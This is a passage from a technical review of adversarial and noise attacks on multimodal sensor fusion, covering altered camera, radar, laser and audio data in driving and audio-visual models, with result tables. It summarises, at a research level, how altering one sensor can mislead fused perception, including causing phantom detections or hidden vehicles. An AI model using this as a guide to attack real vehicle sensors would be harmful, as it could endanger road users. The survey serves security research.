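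Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, gives partial protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, ran both attacks on 23 image models trained this way. The attacks could still raise or lower confidence, but they generally didn't cause the complete breakdown seen in undefended models. In one test, they used the overconfidence attack to disguise images from unfamiliar categories. Five of six models could still tell these from familiar images better than chance. The sixth model's score fell from 0.840 to 0.348, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant protection from adversarial training against their attack, which treats right and wrong answers differently.

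Most of the 23 models were also underconfident on unaltered images. If a designer hardened only the camera's network in a fusion system, its confidence scores might be lower than those of an unhardened radar network of equal accuracy. The system would then give the camera less weight than the radar, even on a clear day with no attacker. The study did not test for this effect.

### What altered confidence would do to a weight

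None of these studies of single-input models passed the altered confidence to a fusion rule. The effect on a weight can still be calculated, and it depends heavily on the rule. The table gives a camera the average confidences from the traffic-sign test and adds an imaginary second sensor whose confidence stays at 0.80. The first rule makes weights proportional to confidence. The second makes them proportional to 1/(1 − confidence), so a small expected error gets a large weight, much as in inverse-variance weighting.

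| State of the camera | Its confidence | Its weight, first rule | Its weight, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.980 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Underconfidence attack | 0.591 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence attack | 0.998 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

The underconfidence attack reduces the camera's influence under both rules, even though the camera's answer is still right. The system then relies more on a sensor that may be worse at the task, as in the earlier example where swapped weights made a system miss a pedestrian. An attack can therefore lower the accuracy of the fused system without changing the accuracy of the camera's own network.

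The overconfidence attack has little effect under the first rule because the camera's confidence was already near its maximum. It would do more harm to an input that deserves low confidence, such as a sign in fog that the network has misread. A good weighting rule would normally discount that reading, but the false confidence created by the attack would let it keep its weight or gain more.

### An evidential method with one view attacked

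Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on fusion in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*. They used PIE, a set of 680 photographs of 68 people's faces, and described each photograph by three sets of numbers, called views, one recording brightness and two recording texture. They trained on 80 per cent of the photographs, tested on the remaining 136 and repeated the experiment five times. For each test photograph, they chose one view at random and used a standard method for causing wrong classifications to make small changes to its numbers, leaving the other two views unchanged.

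Wang and colleagues' main example is ECML, a 2024 evidential fusion method designed to handle conflicting views. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 93.68 per cent to 41.62 per cent. Its reported uncertainty should have risen, but it dropped below the level for unaltered photographs. A system that referred cases to a human only when uncertainty was high would have referred fewer of them while making far more mistakes. Wang and colleagues show the uncertainties in a graph without printed values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

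The simpler rule of Han and colleagues, which merges views differently from ECML, shows how this can happen. Suppose two unaltered views each have evidence of 10, 1 and 1 for three classes. Each view alone has an uncertainty of 0.20, and the fused uncertainty is 0.05. An attack then changes the second view's evidence to 1, 100 and 1. Because the formula counts a large amount of evidence as certainty, whatever produced it, that view's uncertainty falls to 0.03 and the fused uncertainty falls to 0.02, even though the fused belief in the wrong class is 0.87.

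Accuracy fell for more than one method and on more than one dataset. The next table gives the results for ECML and the 2021 method of Han and colleagues on all six datasets in the study, with one randomly chosen view attacked.

| Dataset | Views | ECML, clean | ECML, attacked | Han and colleagues, clean | Han and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 93.7% | 41.6% | 91.9% | 17.8% |
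| Scene (places) | 3 | 73.2% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Leaves (plant species) | 3 | 94.6% | 54.4% | 86.8% | 21.0% |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | 5 | 41.2% | 16.8% | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| MSRC (objects and scenes) | 5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 3 | 95.2% | 18.3% | 95.4% | 31.3% |

In every row, most of the views were unaltered (two of three or four of five). That would be enough for a majority vote to work among noiseless sensors that measure the same quantity. These methods combine amounts of evidence rather than count votes, so one view with very strong evidence can override several with moderate evidence. Having five views may have helped on MSRC, but that dataset has only 42 test images, and ECML's accuracy under attack varied widely between runs. On NUS-WIDE, which also has five views, both methods lost more than half of their accuracy.

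Methods that estimate reliability without evidential formulas also failed. Two of them, QMF and PDF, weight each view by its estimated uncertainty or confidence. On PIE, the attack cut QMF's accuracy from 88.8 to 18.8 per cent and PDF's from 90.9 to 11.3 per cent. The best existing method on that dataset, TMNR, which was designed for training data with wrong labels, still had 73.7 per cent, and Wang and colleagues' proposed repair kept 89.0 per cent. Among the existing methods, the comparison of uncertainty before and after the attack covers only ECML on PIE.

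The three views of a face in PIE all come from one photograph. Any physical change in front of the camera would alter all of them, so this exact attack is possible only on stored numbers. The experiment is direct evidence that a fusion rule can become more certain as one of its inputs gets worse, but it does not show whether an attacker could produce the same effect by interfering with a real camera, microphone or radar.

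### Whether uncertainties from separate modalities are comparable

Even without an attack, a weighting rule needs uncertainty estimates that are comparable across sensors as well as sensibly responsive to damage. An uncertainty of 0.2 from the camera's network should mean the same as 0.2 from the radar's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* that training evidential networks separately doesn't guarantee this.

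The reason is that uncertainty in these methods depends on the total amount of evidence. Evidence of 4, 1 and 1 for three classes gives an uncertainty of 0.33. Evidence of 40, 10 and 10 favours the first class in the same proportion but gives 0.05. Training pushes each network to produce more evidence for the right class than for the others, but it doesn't set a common scale across networks. In a small demonstration, Zhang and colleagues fed the same features to networks of different depth and got different uncertainties. On Caltech, a set of object photographs, views with the same stated uncertainty differed in accuracy.

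Uncertainty estimates can also be far off in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answer was right. On unaltered PIE data, the 2024 conflict-handling method that Wang and colleagues attacked was right 95.3 per cent of the time, and the gap was 87 percentage points. With accuracy that high, the method's stated confidence must have been far too low. Its uncertainty was therefore a poor measure of its error rate even before an attack, but a fall in uncertainty as errors increase is still a change in the wrong direction.

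To put the estimates on one scale, the researchers tried calibrating each network's uncertainty on held-out data and, separately, normalising the strength of its evidence. They compared both methods with a router, a network that takes all views together as input and sets the weights. On six datasets, the router's average accuracy was 0.91 points higher than that of the best version using separate uncertainties, and its confidence was better calibrated. Rescaling therefore did not fully solve the problem, though the remaining loss in accuracy was small.

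The router's average weight for a view closely followed that view's general accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78. On individual samples, the correlation between a view's weight and whether the view was right was only 0.18. The router had mostly learned which views are good in general, but defending against an attack requires detecting when a usually good view is wrong on a particular sample.

Another test came closer to interference. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the numbers in each view by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99, which weakens some views more than others. On LandUse, a set of images classified by land use, the router method had classified 80.5 per cent of images correctly in the main test. With two different sets of factors, it scored 64.0 and 65.2 per cent. It still beat the four rival methods, the best of which scored 57.6 and 56.9 per cent. However, no adversary chose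 the factors to cause a particular error.

### When dynamic weighting does worse than fixed weighting

If reliability estimates are poor enough, a system may do better to ignore them. In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the picture in clips from CREMA-D, the emotion dataset used in the earlier tests of learned weights. Weights that adapted to each clip sometimes gave lower accuracy than fixed ones.

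One cause was the uncertainty estimate. A common method, probabilistic embedding, represents each input as a range of possible features and treats a wide range as a sign of uncertainty. The estimate did not respond to mild noise, an unnoticed degradation in this report's terms, so the weights hardly changed. It responded only partly to extreme noise, so the system still gave the picture considerable weight.

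The other cause was modality preference. Regardless of noise, the network relied more on sound, which was easier to learn from. Wei and colleagues measured this by dropping each modality in turn and seeing how much the output changed. On a scale where 1 means equal reliance, sound scored 1.6 and the picture 0.4, so sound had 80% of the influence even when the weights were nominally equal. If noise then leads the system to set the weights at 0.7 for sound and 0.3 for the picture, sound's share rises to about 90%. This reduces the picture's influence twice, and the system loses information that was still usable in the noisy picture.

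Their method corrects for this preference and trains the uncertainty estimate on known amounts of noise. On CREMA-D, with moderate noise in half of the data, it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for the best earlier method with adaptive weights. Without the correction, accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent.

These results do not show that fixed weights are better in general. In the same comparison, a simple late-fusion system scored 49.5 per cent, below every method with adaptive weights. The systems also differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of adaptive weights alone, but it suggests that even imperfect reliability estimates can help against random noise.

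These tests involve random noise and a bias from training, not an adversary, so they do not measure a security advantage of fixed weights. When weights are fixed, an attacker cannot change them by altering one sensor's data. The attacked sensor can still report something false, but it cannot reduce the influence of the other sensors.

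## Driving-dataset experiments with one of camera, laser scanner or radar altered

Researchers alter the recorded images, radar points or laser points from one sensor and run the fusion network on the result. Much of this work uses nuScenes, a dataset of drives through Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. Researchers usually measure object detection by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

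### Camera-radar fusion

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five fusion models on nuScenes, altering one sensor at a time. CRN and RADIANT detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. The researchers altered the images in eight ways: three kinds of blur that dirt on a lens might cause, four kinds of motion blur and one lens distortion. They altered the radar data by changing distances, adding false points or removing points. None of the alterations relied on the models' internal workings or was designed to produce a particular wrong answer.

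The table compares the strongest Gaussian blur with the largest radar error, in which distances were wrong by 200 per cent. It gives mAP for the detection models and the average distance error in metres for the others.

| Model | Clean → blurred camera | Change | Clean → wrong radar distances | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 → 0.353 | −25% | 0.575 → 0.530 | −8% |
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 → 0.272 | −25% | 0.380 → 0.365 | −4% |
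| RC-PDA (error) | 0.83 → 1.91 | +130% | 0.88 → 1.07 | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.04 → 10.53 | +417% | 2.04 → 2.31 | +13% |
| DORN (error) | 2.38 → 4.68 | +96% | 2.26 → 2.64 | +17% |

Most of the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so the percentages are a better guide than the raw numbers. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, and the table uses the one whose clean error is closer to that in the radar test. None of the other radar alterations harmed CRN more than the wrong distances did. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered its mAP by 3 per cent, and adding half as many false points as real ones lowered it by 7 per cent. Adding 10 per cent false points slightly raised the scores of both detection models, so very small differences in these results mean little.

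Moderate blur lowered CRN's score almost as much as strong blur, to 0.362 compared with 0.353. At their strongest settings, all eight image alterations left the score between 0.353 and 0.373. The scores probably varied so little because the researchers altered only the front camera. Once its images were useless, a stronger alteration could do no more harm, and the model still had five good cameras. The loss of a quarter is therefore roughly the effect of losing one camera out of six, and the comparison with radar may understate how much these models depend on cameras.

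In distance estimation, Cam&mmWave allows the most direct comparison of blur with the radar alteration because its clean error was the same in both tests. Blur multiplied that error by five, while the radar alteration added about 27 centimetres. Even the weakest vertical motion blur raised the error by 251 per cent. Zhou and colleagues give that figure for distance estimation in general, but it comes from this model alone. At the same setting, the error rose by 48 per cent for RC-PDA and 104 per cent for DORN. Distance error and mAP are on different scales, so the larger percentages for distance error do not prove that distance estimation is the more fragile task.

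### Why altered radar did less harm

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. The networks rely mainly on image features because a camera supplies dense data, while a radar supplies only scattered points. Detection models commonly first propose objects from the image, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They give those points a learned confidence weight, and some models rely on the camera when radar support is poor. A false radar point with no matching object in the image therefore seldom affects the result. Distance-estimation models use the radar's distances more directly, which would explain why radar errors reach their output more easily.

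This filtering resembles the outlier test in a Kalman filter, except that it compares radar points with the camera's proposals instead of a running estimate. Both methods can reject correct measurements when the proposals or the estimate are wrong. For example, if the radar correctly measures a van ahead but blur hides the van in the image, the model may discard the radar points because they match no proposal. Filtering and weighting of this kind limit the harm from bad radar data but do not reduce the model's dependence on the camera.

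The researchers inferred this account from the design of the models and did not test it. They did not switch off the filters, change the weights or record how the weights responded to an alteration. Other explanations could also account for the results. The camera alterations may have been more severe, since no common scale relates a blurred image to a wrong radar distance. Radar may also contribute so little to these models that altering it could never reduce performance much. Running each model without any radar, and then with altered radar and no filter, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

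The filters let some false data through. CRN's performance fell more when radar distances were wrong than when 70 per cent of its radar points were removed, so some of the wrong distances must have affected the result. An adversary who knew how a filter matched points to proposals might do more harm than these general alterations did. The study also proposes safeguards but does not evaluate them.

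### Camera-only attacks on camera-laser fusion

In systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, the camera usually matters less, because the scanner measures distance directly and in detail. *MambaFusion* (2026), a fusion method trained to cope with missing sensors, kept 85.2 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 per cent without the laser scanner. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), a similar method, scored 0.674 with both sensors and 0.645 with the scanner alone. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) attributes the large losses of several fusion methods under laser faults to their heavy reliance on laser data. These results might suggest that attacking the camera alone would do little damage.

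In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on six camera-laser models. They altered only the images and assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the model. In one test they altered part of the background and measured the detection of all objects in the scene. In the other they altered part of a target vehicle's image and measured that vehicle's detection score. The first three columns of numbers below give each model's mAP on nuScenes when trained with the camera alone, the laser scanner alone or both. The last two give the losses under attack.

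| Model | Camera alone | Laser alone | Both | Loss of mAP, background altered | Loss of target's score, target altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 57% | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 | 38% | 69% |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 | none | 79% |
| TransFusion | not given | 0.655 | 0.689 | none | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | not given | 0.692 | 0.699 | none | 83% |
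| PointAugmenting | not given | not given | not given | 1% | 76% |

Altering the background reduced the mAP of BEVFusion-PKU from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of BEVFusion-MIT, a separate model with a similar name, from 0.886 to 0.553. BEVFusion-PKU's precision in detecting pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The other four models were almost unaffected.

Altering the target itself worked on all six fusion models. The target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the researchers' 0.3 threshold for a valid detection, while the models detected other objects almost as well as before. In the same test, the target's score fell by 90 per cent with BEVFormer, a camera-only model, and by an average of 79 per cent with the fusion models. Intact laser data therefore gave little protection, even though most of these models can detect objects well from laser data alone.

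An attack on a sensor can therefore reduce accuracy by more than the sensor normally adds. Adding the camera raised DeepInteraction's mAP by only 0.007, yet an attack through the camera removed five-sixths of the target's score. Across nuScenes, a version of BEVFusion-PKU without a camera scores about 4 per cent lower than the full model, whereas the altered background lowered the full model's score by 57 per cent in one scene. These two figures come from different test data, but the gap is so large that the system would very likely have done better in that scene by ignoring the camera.

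Cheng and colleagues also replaced random pixels and, separately, random laser points with noise. The fusion models performed worse with noisy laser data than with noisy images, as the missing-sensor results would suggest. A designer who ranked the sensors by such a test would consider the camera the smaller risk and overlook the harm that deliberately altering its images can do.

These losses were measured on very few scenes. The background test used a single clip in which the car stood still. The researchers developed the alteration on the first half of the clip and measured its effect on the second half. The target test used one other clip and one target vehicle. The results show that the failure exists in all six models, but not how often it would occur in ordinary traffic.

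How far the effects of a background alteration spread may depend more on the network that processes the images than on the fusion step. Both vulnerable models used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. Several of the resistant models used a convolutional network, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional image network, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. However, they compared only sensitivity maps and did not report how much detection improved under attack.

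### How a weaker sensor spoils the fused features

To explain why the less important sensor can do so much damage, Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified fusion layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be image features and b₁, b₂ and b₃ laser features. The layer computes each fused feature cᵢ as a weighted sum of all five:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃.

If an attack changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature changes by wᵢ₁Δ, so a feature is unaffected only if its weight for a₁ is zero. Later layers receive only the sums and have no separate laser result to use instead.

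Giving a sensor a small weight reduces the damage from an attack but does not cap it, because the attack can change that sensor's feature by a large amount. Suppose one fused feature is 0.2 times an image feature plus 0.8 times a laser feature, and the system reports an object when the sum exceeds 0.5. With both features at 1, the sum is 1.0. If an attack drives the image feature to −3, the sum falls to 0.2 and the system no longer reports the object, even though the laser feature is still correct and has four times the weight.

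Late fusion with the same weights limits the camera's influence if each sensor supplies a score between 0 and 1. An attack on the camera can then lower its score from 1 to 0 at most, which reduces the fused score from 1.0 to 0.8, and the system still reports the object. Features inside a network often have no such fixed range, so a camera with a weight of 0.2 can control more than a fifth of the decision.

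This fits Yang and colleagues' bound, which depends on how easily a modality's features change and how much the classifier relies on them. A camera with little weight can still be the weak point if its features change easily. That is plausible because small, carefully chosen pixel changes can greatly alter an image network's features.

Accidental damage can spread in the same way. *SARFusion* (2026), a fusion method for bad weather, addresses the risk that degraded data from one sensor can interfere with reliable evidence from the other when a network combines them tightly. It adapts the fusion to each sensor's reliability in the scene and for each object, which again requires reliability estimates that stay accurate when the data is degraded.

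### Laser-only attacks

The laser scanner is the more important sensor, but early results for fusion under attacks on it were encouraging. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added false laser returns to KITTI, a set of recorded drives around Karlsruhe, without using knowledge of the models. When the false returns had no counterpart in the camera image, they generally caused a false alarm in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts on three of the four fusion models. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even on unaltered data.

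Fusion gave far less protection when the false returns were consistent with the camera's view of a real vehicle. For real vehicles between 15 and 60 metres away, the attack could produce at least one false detection in nearly every case, although its success rate dipped for one fusion model beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, it could also hide about half of the real vehicles from each model except EPNET.

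These percentages count a vehicle as vulnerable if any one of many simulated alterations succeeded, so they measure how widespread the weakness is. An attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often. The comparison between the two kinds of false return is also imperfect, because the 5 per cent refers to individual attempts. Even so, the change from rare success to near-universal vulnerability is too large to come from the difference in counting alone.

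A single camera estimates distance poorly, so the fusion model takes distance from the laser scanner and has no reliable second measurement to check it against. If the laser data place an object in the right direction but at the wrong distance, the image does not contradict them. Reliability weights would not expose the error either, because the camera is working well and its data seem to support the laser data.

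In one recorded scene, Hallyburton and colleagues fed the detections to a Kalman filter with an outlier test, which compares new measurements with earlier ones. Eight of ten alterations still produced a false detection that the filter accepted, and the filter then predicted a collision with a vehicle that did not exist. The test accepted the false measurements because they fitted the track that earlier false measurements had created.

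### Which sensor a model depends on

More recent work shows that the sensors' order of importance changes with the model, the task and the object. The earlier camera-radar and camera-laser results together might suggest a fixed order of laser scanner, camera, then radar.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally added an altered traffic cone to nuScenes recordings and compared two camera-laser models. They tested each model first with an ordinary cone, then with the altered cone in one sensor's data and the ordinary cone in the other's. The table gives each model's average confidence in detecting the cone.

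| What the model received | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cone, both sensors | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Altered cone, camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Altered cone, laser scanner only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Altered cone, both sensors | 0.180 | 0.017 |

BEVFusion lost 46 per cent of its score when the laser scanner's data was altered and 16 per cent when the camera's was. DeepInteraction lost 33 per cent through the laser scanner and 91 per cent through the camera. The more vulnerable sensor therefore differed between the models, even though the same kind of object was used against both. The researchers had full knowledge of both models and prepared a separate cone for each, so the losses also reflect how well each alteration suited its model. DeepInteraction's large loss through the camera is more striking because the researchers changed only the front camera's image, whereas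 they altered the current laser scan and all the earlier ones that the model used.

Traffic cones may be unusual. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera alone detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Detections by the camera alone were most common at 10 to 30 metres, and objects behind the vehicle depended more on the laser scanner than those in front. A model's average reliance on each sensor can therefore hide objects that only one sensor detects. Cao and colleagues describe the learned weights behind these patterns as "neither characterized nor auditable", so a designer cannot simply inspect them to find where an attack on one sensor would matter most.

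Delayed sensor data can also mislead a model, even when their content is unaltered. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) gave fusion models genuine camera or laser data that were slightly out of date. On nuScenes, BEVFusion's mAP for cars fell by 66 per cent, from 0.888 to 0.305, when the laser data were one frame late, but by only 7 per cent when the camera data were one frame late. On KITTI, late laser data reduced the score of an older model, MVXNet, from 0.841 to 0.097, while late camera data made almost no difference.

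In these detection tests, late laser data tended to shift the reported boxes towards where objects had been a moment earlier. The system may still have detected the car but put it in the wrong place, which mAP counts as an error. An old laser scan is as sharp and complete as a new one, so a reliability estimate based only on data quality would have no basis for lowering the old scan's weight.

The order of importance reversed when the task was to track cars from frame to frame. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the accuracy of a tracking model, MMF-JDT, by 73 per cent, and the model depended less on the timing of the laser data. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking relies on the camera because colour and texture help to tell one car from another. When they delayed both sensors, the mismatch between them did more harm to this model than the age of the data. A constant delay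 of five frames in each sensor lowered tracking accuracy by only 1.4 per cent, while random delays that differed between the sensors lowered it by 60.5 per cent.

### What altered recordings leave out

All these experiments change the data after the sensor has recorded them. The radar data in nuScenes, for example, are lists of points that the radar has already extracted from its raw signal. Changing a stored distance by 200 per cent tests how the fusion software handles such an error, but does not show that anyone could cause it on a road. A real radar might reject the interfering signal or produce a different error. Cameras and laser scanners also process what they receive before passing it to the fusion software.

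Cui and colleagues could show an altered cone to the camera and an ordinary one to the laser scanner, but a real cone with a changed shape would affect both sensors. The change in the laser scanner's data could strengthen a real attack by removing good evidence, or weaken it by creating a disagreement that the system detects. The researchers leave tests of manufactured objects with real sensors to future work.

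Scores for single frames do not show what a vehicle would do. A system that misses an object in one frame may still track it from earlier frames, while a brief false alarm at a bad moment may make the car brake. Khan and colleagues list a bias towards short-term evaluation among the gaps in this research. The choice of model also affects how relevant the results are to complete vehicles. When Cheng and colleagues did their work, the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware combined the separate decisions of each sensor instead of using the feature fusion that the attacks had defeated. The researchers therefore did not trace the errors through to driving decisions, apart from a small physical trial and a test of detection in a simulator. Shahriar and colleagues later named Autoware among the systems that use BEVFusion, so the results for that model are more relevant to complete vehicles.

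Two of the laser-data studies used simulated vehicles to show how the errors affected driving decisions. In Hallyburton and colleagues' test, Apollo detected a false object and made an unnecessary emergency stop. They ran Apollo on altered recordings and then replayed its commands in the simulator, because they could not alter the sensor data during the simulation. Shahriar and colleagues delivered outdated laser data to Autoware during a simulated drive. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They had not tried the attack on a physical vehicle, where variable network delays might make the timing harder to control.

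## Experiments with sound and vision

Acoustic masking can reduce the evidence a microphone provides without anyone tampering with its data. Unwanted sound covers the sound of an event, so the recording provides less evidence of whether the event took place. Engineers measure this with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the wanted sound with that of the noise. At 10 decibels (dB) the wanted sound has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the wanted sound.

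### Masking, computed changes and misleading speech

Suppose a car's microphone detects sirens at the same rates as the good sensor in the earlier Chair–Varshney example, so each "no" subtracts 2.20 from the total. Heavy rain on the roof then hides most sirens, and the microphone reports only 15 per cent of them. A "no" should now subtract only 0.06, because the microphone usually reports "no" whether or not there is a siren. A system that keeps the old rates still subtracts 2.20, so it treats a "no" caused by the rain as strong evidence that there is no siren.

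An attacker can instead use the parameters of a network, or of a similar one, to calculate a small change to a recording that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The change is often too faint for a listener to notice, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays high. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested such changes on models that process sound, video and text together. Up to 96 per cent of attacks succeeded with the video and text untouched, but changes computed for one model worked poorly on models of a different design. The study leaves tests with sound played through the air to future work.

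*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that misleading speech on a soundtrack can steer a model's answer even when the picture is unchanged. An estimate of sound quality should fall when noise masks a recording, but it probably won't fall much for clear speech or an inaudible change.

### Computed changes to one channel

An early experiment with an adversary was that of Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* They trained networks to recognise an event from six seconds of sound and one video frame, then used full access to the networks to compute small changes to either input. They used three datasets:

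- MIT-MUSIC has 520 videos of solo performances on 11 instruments.
- Kinetics-Sounds, in their version, has 15,516 clips of 27 human activities.
- AVE has 4,143 videos of 28 kinds of event.

The table gives the percentage of test videos that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Sound only, clean | Picture only, clean | Both, clean | Both, sound altered | Both, picture altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
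| MIT-MUSIC | 59.6 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 36.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 | 36.4 | 26.4 |
| AVE | 29.9 | 65.2 | 70.4 | 40.6 | 24.9 |

Combining sound and picture helped on clean data. Under attack, the combined network always did worse than a network that used only the unaltered channel. On MIT-MUSIC, adding sound to the picture raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while altering the sound lowered it by 36.5 points. Attacks through the camera on camera-laser models showed the same imbalance between gain and loss.

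When the attacker altered both inputs, the combined network was right 15.4 per cent of the time on MIT-MUSIC, compared with 11.5 per cent for an attacked picture-only network. On Kinetics-Sounds the combined network did worse than the picture-only network, at 8.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent.

Tian and Xu also compared five ways of merging sound and picture features on MIT-MUSIC. Summing adds the two lists of features number by number, while concatenation places one list after the other. FiLM uses the sound features to rescale and shift the picture features. In the two gated methods, each channel's features control how much of the other channel passes through.

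| Fusion method | Clean | Sound altered | Picture altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.5 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Concatenation | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 |
| FiLM | 83.7 | 28.9 | 39.4 |
| Gated sum | 89.4 | 33.7 | 44.2 |
| Gated concatenation | 89.4 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

Concatenation withstood altered sound much better than summing did, perhaps because it keeps the two sets of features separate until the final layer. The gated forms scored below their ungated versions in all four comparisons, but the gaps were only one to seven videos in a test set of 104. Such gates could plausibly do harm because the sound features control how much of the picture gets through, so altered sound could also suppress an intact picture. The study did not report the gate values, so it does not show whether this happened.

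*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) also used Kinetics-Sounds but reported a very different result for sound. Before any alteration, the network was right 86.5 per cent of the time. Altering the sound lowered this only to 85.6 per cent, but altering the picture lowered it to 6.6 per cent. The network analysed movement across video frames, so its picture channel probably carried more information than the single frame in the earlier study. The two studies also measured the size of a change differently, so it is unsafe to compare their results directly.

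On AudioSet, a collection of about two million clips labelled by sound, altering either channel lowered the network's mean average precision, from 0.427 to 0.310 with altered sound and to 0.339 with altered pictures. A sound-only network scored 0.383 on clean data, so here too the system would have done better without the altered pictures.

### When a model relies mainly on one channel

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, examined this dependence by blanking out random stretches of sound or video in Kinetics-Sounds. They call this masking too, but it removes data instead of covering it with noise. When they blanked out up to 30 per cent of each clip, losing video reduced accuracy by 12.3 per cent more than losing the same share of sound, and they concluded that the model relied mainly on vision.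 Because the gaps were random, this result does not measure what an adversary could do.

Gaps in both channels at the same moments did more harm than gaps at different moments, so each channel could partly make up for gaps in the other. The same study also used one model to compute combined changes to sound and picture, then tried them on other models. A basic attack fooled seven other models 31.7 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest version fooled all eight models in the study 95.2 per cent of the time. An attacker who can alter both channels may therefore not need access to the exact model, but these figures do not measure the effect of altering sound alone.

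If a model relies mainly on vision, noise at the microphone should have little effect on it. Damage to the camera is more serious, even if the system detects it, because the model has learned little from sound that could replace the picture. The reverse is true of a model that relies mainly on sound.

Modality preference depends on the network as well as the data. On the same dataset, Yang and colleagues' networks were more vulnerable to altered sound. Preference also changes with the task. Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *AVROBUSTBENCH* with one network design trained on two datasets. They applied 15 kinds of damage at high severity, including computer-generated noise and recordings of rain and crowds.

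| Dataset | Clean | Video damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 65.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 58.2% |

These experiments tested non-adversarial damage to sound and video. Sound mattered more on VGGSound, where the classes are sound events, and video mattered more on Kinetics-Sounds. On both datasets, damaging both channels reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from damaging each one alone.

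Adjusting a network while it is in use can raise or lower its accuracy. On VGGSound with damaged sound, accuracy was 50.5 per cent without adjustment. READ, which retunes how the network relates sound to picture, raised it to 53.3 per cent. TENT, which retunes the scaling of the network's internal features, lowered it to 28.9 per cent, even though the video was intact.

### How weights change as noise rises

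Speech recognition offers the best evidence on sensor weights, because a system can combine a speaker's voice with their lip movements. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The studies below all added noise to existing recordings, and none included an adversary.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Router-Gated Cross-Modal Feature Fusion*, estimated the reliability of the sound from its agreement with the picture. One network predicts the picture's features from the sound, and the system measures the similarity s between the prediction and the real features. It then multiplies the picture's contribution by

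g = tanh(1 − s),

along with a learned constant. A similarity of 0.9 gives g = 0.10, while 0.3 gives 0.60. The average similarity fell steadily as noise rose, whether the noise was babble (many people talking), music or natural sounds. The estimate therefore moved in the right direction.

This mechanism also improved accuracy. When babble was as loud as the speaker, it reduced the word error rate of a network trained only on clean speech from 35.9 per cent to 21.4 per cent. Training on noisy speech lowered the rate more, to 14.1 per cent without the mechanism and 12.7 per cent with it.

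Lim and colleagues assumed that the video was clean, and their formula depends on this. The similarity measures agreement between sound and picture, so an altered picture could lower it just as noise in the sound does. The system would then attribute the drop to the sound and give the altered picture more weight. They did not test altered video.

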